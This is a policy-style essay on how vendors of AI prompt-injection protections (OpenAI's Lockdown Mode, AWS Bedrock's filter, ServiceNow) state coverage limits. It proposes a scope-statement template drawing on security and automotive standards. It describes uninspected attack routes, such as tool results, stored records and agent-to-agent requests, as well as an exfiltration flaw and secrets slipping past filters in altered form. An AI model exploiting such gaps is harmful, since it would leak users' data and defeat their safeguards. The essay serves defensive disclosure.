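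The filter and the scoring checked for much the same thing. If the chatbot revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter would let it through and the scoring would record no leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The finding of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter blocked the text it was programmed to block, but it is weaker evidence that no secret got out.

The task was also narrow. The attacker typed every message as the user, so the study didn't test indirect injection, and each attack had to succeed in one message. The filter can only protect information specified in advance. It could stop the facilities assistant from revealing a password, but an employee's mailbox contains far too much private information to list, and much of it belongs in useful replies. The filter also wouldn't stop the assistant from changing a ticket's priority.

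Deep and colleagues conclude that designers must enforce security in application code and not rely on the model under attack. Their results only partly support this. The screening of users' messages, which was partly done by ordinary code, failed first. When the researchers combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for even one complete secret to have leaked in its exact form.

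The filter worked, they explain, because it had a short list of secrets to look for, while an attacker can word a request in endless ways. Lockdown Mode is somewhere in between. ChatGPT has far fewer ways to send data out than there are ways to word an attack, but the page-preview flaw shows that OpenAI had missed at least one.

Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's services. Its most practical advice is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions, which customers can do without buying anything. Because a model can't reveal a password it never received, this is also a capability restriction.

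### How well OpenAI states the limits

OpenAI's help page is a good scope statement, meaning a vendor's account of what a protection covers, what it leaves out and what it assumes. OpenAI names the harm it wants to prevent and lists the features users will lose. It warns that hostile text can still get in and that data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. A careful reader could work out that a hostile file remains a problem, whereas customers can't tell from ServiceNow's claim to cover all generative AI features how the protection applies to stored records.

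The warning about unforeseen combinations is honest, and Check Point's finding supported it, but users can't do much with it. They would learn more from a record of past failures. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* had the same list of restrictions on 31 October as in early December, and neither version mentions the page-preview flaw. The list didn't need to change because OpenAI had already fixed the flaw, but a customer deciding how far to trust the mode would want to know that the flaw had existed.

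OpenAI has also changed the page's wording without showing readers what changed. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes the February version, which described the mode as "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker. By June the word was "limiting", which is more accurate given the exceptions for apps and Codex, but someone who had read only the February version would still have the stronger promise in mind. In June, according to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". By the end of October it had replaced this with a statement that prompt injection is a known security risk.

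Users who never open the help page have mainly the name to go by. "Lockdown" suggests that nothing gets in or out, so they may expect the mode to keep hostile text away from ChatGPT or to cover Codex, much as people expected private browsing to hide them from their employers. OpenAI shows a "LOCKDOWN MODE" label beside the text box, a useful reminder that the mode is on for that chat, but the label doesn't show employees which apps their company's administrator has allowed.

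## How a safety feature can state its scope and limits

OpenAI decided for itself which of Lockdown Mode's limits to publish, as every vendor of an AI protection does. Other fields have more settled ways of stating the conditions under which a safety claim holds. Three useful examples are the documents developers write for formal security evaluations, Microsoft's rules for fixing flaws in Windows, and the operating conditions developers set for automated driving.

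### The Common Criteria security target

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In a document called a security target, the developer states what the evaluators will examine, the threats it should counter and the assumptions behind it. Under Common Criteria (2022), a developer may submit only part of a product, but nobody should then present the result as an evaluation of the whole. A vendor that submitted only its detector would have to make clear that the evaluation did not cover the software that fetches tickets.

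Each threat in a security target consists of an attacker, something worth protecting and a harmful action. One of the standard's examples is a paid expert hacker who copies confidential files from a company's network. For the facilities assistant, the threat could be a supplier who can file tickets but can't log in as staff, and who wants to change a ticket's priority. Calling it just "prompt injection" would leave out who is attacking, by which route and for what purpose.

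The security target also separates what the evaluators check from what they assume. Suppose an operating system is secure only if outsiders have no way to reach it except one file-transfer protocol. The evaluators assume that this condition holds, and the customer has to meet it, perhaps with a firewall. A product's developer may make assumptions only about the product's surroundings. AWS could therefore assume that its customers' developers will tag the user's text, but not that its own filter will recognise an attack.

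An evaluation also applies only to certain versions and settings. Microsoft (2021) wrote a security target for named versions of Windows, including the May 2020 update of Windows 10. Most products have many possible settings, but the instructions for an evaluated product may allow only one combination of them. A customer who chooses another combination can't rely on the evaluation.

The weak point is the list of threats. Common Criteria doesn't cover how a developer arrives at the list, although the standard says the value of an evaluation depends strongly on that list. A vendor could list only typed attacks, pass the evaluation and truthfully advertise the certificate. The certificate would then help the head of facilities only if she read the list.

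Customers can reduce this problem by writing a protection profile, which sets security requirements for a type of product. A profile for prompt-injection detectors could make inspecting tool results a requirement for any vendor that claims to meet the profile.

### Microsoft's promises about Windows

Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide whether to fix a reported Windows vulnerability with a security update. Under these criteria, the company intends to issue an update or guidance if the vulnerability defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted to be more open with customers and security researchers about which vulnerabilities it intended to fix.

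A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust, such as the files of two users. Microsoft makes the same promise for some security features, but not for those it calls "defense-in-depth" features. These make attacks harder, but design limitations can prevent them from fully stopping a threat. The table gives examples.

| Windows component | Goal | Does Microsoft intend to fix bypasses? |
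|---|---|---|
| User boundary | One user can't reach another's data without authorisation | Yes |
| BitLocker | Nobody can obtain encrypted data from the disk while the device is off | Yes |
| Windows Defender Application Control | Only programs that the device's policy allows can run | Yes, unless the bypass uses an allowed program or needs administrator rights |
| AppLocker | Unauthorised applications can't run | Not by default |
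| Windows Server Containers | Keep applications' resources separate | Not a boundary between hostile customers |

BitLocker's goal includes a condition, so a reader can see that the promise doesn't cover a laptop stolen while running. AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control have almost the same goal, but Microsoft promises to fix bypasses of only one of them, and a customer couldn't tell that from their names or goals.

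Microsoft also lists components that people commonly mistake for boundaries, and adds that nothing is a boundary unless the company names it as one, so customers know how to interpret an omission. ServiceNow doesn't mention stored records when it describes what Guardian covers, so its customers have to guess whether Guardian inspects them. If ServiceNow said that Guardian covers only the routes listed, customers would know to assume that it doesn't inspect stored records.

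Microsoft's criteria apply to Windows, not to its AI products, but by the same logic a prompt-injection detector would be a defence-in-depth feature, because it can't recognise every attack. Parts of Lockdown Mode are closer to a boundary. If the goal is to stop all live web requests from leaving the chat, a single request shows that the protection has failed. A vendor that classified its protections this way would tell customers in advance which bypasses it would treat as flaws. ServiceNow's customers learned only after Costello's test that the company regarded one agent enlisting another as intended behaviour.

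Microsoft's criteria are a statement of intent, and the company reserves the right to make exceptions. But it also publishes a dated list of revisions, which shows, for example, that in January 2019 it added containers to the features it does not treat as security boundaries. OpenAI gave readers no such list when it weakened its description of Lockdown Mode from "preventing" to "limiting".

### The operating conditions of an automated car

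Developers of automated driving systems define an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the industry's definition of this as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, area, time of day and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

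In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that under the draft rules manufacturers would have to describe the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users a system can handle. They would also have to monitor the system in use and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

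The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* explains that, besides describing the vehicle's operating conditions, developers must show that it drives safely within them and detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then hand control to a human driver or reach a state of minimum risk. If the developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions.

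An AI agent could do something similar. The facilities assistant might operate on the condition that the detector scores every ticket before the model reads it. If a new tool returned unscored tickets, the software could stop the assistant from changing records, or require a clerk's approval, until someone fixed the gap. The software could check this condition just by recording which text the detector has scored, whereas a car has to judge from its sensors whether the rain is too heavy. It would be much harder for the software to notice that attackers had switched to a kind of attack the detector can't recognise.

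Customers can compare such conditions only if developers describe them in the same terms. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes an international standard with a shared classification of driving conditions. Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* reports that an industry group also published common terms in 2020, partly to match users' expectations to what the vehicles could do. AI vendors don't yet agree on whether an attack typed by the user counts as prompt injection, so they would need a shared list of attack routes before customers could compare their statements.

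### A template for prompt-injection protections

A vendor could adapt these ideas into a scope statement with seven entries.

| Entry | What the vendor writes | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Routes inspected | Each place where the detector receives text | The evaluated part of a product in a security target |
| Routes not inspected | The other known routes, and a rule that the protection doesn't cover unnamed ones | Microsoft's list of non-boundaries |
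| Action on detection | Whether the software blocks, logs or asks a person, and whether it does so before the agent can act | An automated car's move to a safe state |
| Default state | What customers get if they change nothing | None; ServiceNow's protection shows the need, because it can be on and only log |
| Configuration assumed | What the customer must set up for the other entries to be true | Assumptions in a security target |
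| Test evidence | Kinds of attack, detection and false-alarm rates, settings, date, and whether the attackers could adapt | Proof that a car is safe within its conditions |
| Changes that trigger a review | Changes to the product or its use that could make another entry wrong | An automated car's detection of conditions it wasn't designed for |

The test entry needs several details because a detector's score can vary widely with the kind of attack. A useful entry, with invented figures, might be: "Caught 70% of 500 instructions hidden in tool results, with 1% false alarms, at High strength, in October 2026. Not tested against attackers who revise their attacks." The facilities office could learn more from this than from an unexplained 99% score.

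The review entry deals with cases where the product changes but the protection stays the same. Adding a tool, connecting another agent, reading from a new source of text or replacing the detector's model should trigger a review. With this entry, someone in the facilities office would have rechecked the detector's coverage on the day IT let the assistant update records.

Often the vendor can complete only part of the statement. AWS knows which interfaces need tags, but only the customer's developers know whether they added them. The head of facilities therefore needs a copy that her assistant's developers have completed. They can use the vendor's entry for the assumed configuration as a checklist.

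### The template filled in for Amazon Bedrock

These entries for Bedrock's prompt-attack filter come from AWS's public documentation.

| Entry | Bedrock's prompt-attack filter |
|---|---|
| Routes inspected | User prompts. On InvokeModel and its streaming version, only text inside tags. |
| Routes not inspected | Untagged text on those two interfaces; tool results on Converse; messages between agents at the tool layer. |
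| Action on detection | Block, or detect without acting. The customer chooses. |
| Default state | No filtering until the customer creates a guardrail and configures the filter. |
| Configuration assumed | The application uses the guardrail, its strength is above None, and developers tag the right text. |
| Test evidence | **Blank.** No detection rates, attack samples or test dates. |
| Changes that trigger a review | **Blank.** |

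Most of the information exists, but a customer would have to piece it together. AWS doesn't mention tool results or messages between agents on its page about the filter, and describes those limits on two other pages. A developer who read only the first page could still be unsure whether a tool result counts as part of a prompt.

The entry for the action also has a small gap, which one added sentence would fix. Developers who create a guardrail through code can leave the action unspecified, and AWS doesn't explain on that page what the filter does in that case.

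The missing test evidence is a more serious problem, because a customer can set the strength to High without knowing what share of attacks the filter catches at that level, or how many more it catches than at Medium. AWS could publish those rates without revealing how the filter works. There is also no list of changes that trigger a review, so customers have to decide for themselves whether to repeat their tests after moving from the Classic to the Standard tier.

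### What the law requires

Vendors in the United States mainly have to avoid deceiving customers. In November 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced a settlement with the video-meeting company Zoom. According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), Zoom had been promising since at least June 2016 that every meeting had end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants decrypt what they send each other. The FTC alleged that Zoom's servers kept keys that could give the company access, and that Zoom advertised 256-bit encryption keys but used 128-bit ones. PYMNTS's *Zoom Strikes FTC Settlement Over Deceptive Privacy Practices* reports that, according to the complaint, Zoom's claims gave users "a false sense of security".

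Zoom did encrypt its meetings, but the protection was weaker than the name "end-to-end encryption" suggested. That term has a definite meaning, which Zoom's encryption did not meet, so its claim was false. The case applies only partly to prompt injection, because a setting called "prompt injection protection" does protect against some prompt injection even if it inspects only typed messages.

The FTC also alleged that Zoom described a Mac update as minor bug fixes without adequately disclosing that it would install software to bypass a safeguard in Apple's browser. A vendor can therefore get into trouble for leaving out something important, but the case doesn't show that a broad name is deceptive by itself.

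The FTC finalized the settlement by a 3–2 vote on 19 January 2021. The order forbids Zoom from misrepresenting its security features and generally lasts 20 years. It binds only Zoom, but the underlying ban on deceptive practices applies to most companies that do business in the United States, including those that sell AI products. That ban doesn't require vendors to publish any particular list of limits.

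From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers to describe a product's intended purpose and security properties, and to explain how changes to the product can affect the security of data. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that could create significant cybersecurity risks. An uninspected route could well be one of those circumstances, but the Act doesn't require a list of routes.

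The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, plus any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. It would probably cover an AI assistant that people install on their laptops, including the maker's cloud service behind it, but probably not a cloud platform such as Bedrock bought as a service on its own. For products on the market before the deadline, the duty to inform users applies only if the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification.

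The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe any changes to the system that the provider had planned when it first assessed whether the system met the rules. These requirements closely match the template's entries for test evidence and review. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so its employees might never see them.

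Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

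An assistant that sorts tickets about broken chairs probably isn't high-risk. If the company bought a similar assistant to rank job applicants, that assistant's provider would have to give the company these instructions. A business that sold the provider a detector would not directly have this duty. A hosted office assistant could therefore remain outside both EU requirements even after August 2028, so its customers would depend on what the vendor chooses to publish.

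### Objections to publishing limits

One objection is that few customers will read a scope statement. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who voted against the Zoom settlement, pointed out that small businesses often have no security staff and so rely on what vendors tell them. Formal documents can also be very long, such as Microsoft's 169-page security target for Windows. Even short explanations may do little, as the study of private browsing found.

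A statement can still help customers who never read it. Chopra also mentioned guides that compare video services on everything from encryption to price, and their writers need specific claims to work with, as do regulators. The FTC could check Zoom's claim against where the company kept its keys, but it would find it much harder to show that "prompt injection protection" was false. If a vendor writes "inspects tool results", anyone can check that claim with a harmless test ticket. Auditors could also add the entry to their lists of rules, which now cover little more than the filter's settings.

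Publishing a feature's gaps could also save attackers some time, for example by telling them that a detector ignores tool results. But a determined attacker can often learn this by testing another copy of the product, while an ordinary customer is unlikely to run such tests. Microsoft has published its Windows criteria since 2018, including the features whose bypasses it doesn't plan to fix by default, and has twice added to its list of what it doesn't treat as a security boundary. This suggests that Microsoft still thinks publication is worthwhile, though some attackers may have benefited.

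A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose 100 companies use an agent with an uninspected route. If the vendor doesn't publish the gap, 10 of them require a person to approve the agent's actions, which leaves 90 exposed. If it does publish the gap, 40 require approval and 60 remain exposed. Assuming that approval stops the attacks, the total number of successful attacks falls unless publication increases the attacks on each exposed company by more than half:

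Break-even increase = companies exposed before ÷ companies exposed after = 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 times

The numbers are invented, and the total doesn't show that the 60 companies that took no action would be worse off if attacks increased at all. A vendor should therefore warn existing customers directly and give them time to act before it publishes the gap more widely.

Customers need to know that a detector doesn't inspect tool results, because they can respond by requiring approval, but a vendor still working on a fix doesn't need to tell them exactly which link formats a filter fails to recognise. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to disclose vulnerabilities they have fixed, but in justified cases they may wait until users have had the chance to install the update.

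Some vendors may also worry that caveats will discourage customers from using a protection that would help them. But if few people read caveats, as another objection holds, caveats can't discourage many customers. People in the padlock survey were less willing to continue with an order when the padlock was missing, but this is weak evidence about caveats because the survey removed a reassuring sign and didn't add an explanation. Warning labels on a flattering AI system, meanwhile, did little to reduce its influence.

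A caveat about a safety feature can discourage people from using it only if they have to decide whether to use it. Windows places programs at unpredictable locations in memory, which makes some attacks harder, and Microsoft lists this among the features whose bypasses it doesn't promise to fix. Most people never decide whether to use this feature, so the caveat doesn't discourage them. For a setting that customers must switch on, the vendor can put the benefit first: "Blocks many attacks typed into the chat. Doesn't check tickets." The vendor could test whether the second sentence discourages people by showing it to a random half of new customers and comparing how many in each group switch the protection on.

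### Safer defaults, narrower names and a status for each route

Vendors could also use scope statements to reduce false assurance without relying on customers to read anything long. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Option | How it helps someone who reads no documentation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Indirectly, through auditors, regulators and reviewers | Few administrators will read it |
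| Safer defaults | She gets the protection without doing anything | More false alarms and delay, and no help on a route the product can't inspect |
| Narrower name | She sees the main limit next to the switch | No room for detection rates or exceptions |
| Status for each route | She can see which routes the detector is checking | A weak check can look like a strong one |

Safer defaults help the most people because many customers never change a setting. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have secure default settings, although a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Microsoft could turn on document protection by default, and ServiceNow could block attacks by default. But blocking also interrupts harmless work, and an office that loses a morning's tickets to a false alarm may turn the protection off. A vendor could reduce this problem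 by blocking suspected attacks only when the agent can change records or send data, and logging them when it can only display text.

Giving a feature a narrower name takes little work. The head of facilities would have a much better idea of what her detector does if it were called "chat message screening" instead of "prompt injection protection". Microsoft already has separate controls for user prompt attacks and document attacks. A modest name wouldn't prevent every mistake, as the survey of driver-assistance names showed, and "chat message screening" would become too narrow if the vendor later added inspection of tickets. But a customer who underestimates a protection is less likely to take a risk because of it.

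A status for each route would be the most informative option for someone who looks only at the settings page. In the facilities office, the page might show "Chat messages: checked and blocked", "Supplier tickets: not checked" and "Requests from other agents: unknown". The vendor should base each status on the text the detector receives, because a setting may be on while the application sends the detector nothing. AWS can already report how many characters a guardrail checked, so at least some of the data exists.

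Such a display could itself cause false assurance. "Checked" would be accurate even if the detector caught only 2% of the attacks in tickets, so the display should link to the test results for each route. It should also mark an unknown route as a problem to investigate and not show it in the same green as a checked one. People may still overlook a change in the display, as many did with the Mercedes steering icon.

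The software can respond to a change automatically instead of relying on someone to notice it, as an automated car does when it leaves its design conditions. If IT connected the facilities assistant to a new supplier database, the status for that route would change to "not checked", and the assistant would need a clerk's approval for every priority change until someone sent the new records through the detector. This would work only where the vendor controls the agent or the developer reports each new source, but there it is better than a display alone, because the supplier's ticket would keep its place in the queue even if nobody opened the settings page.
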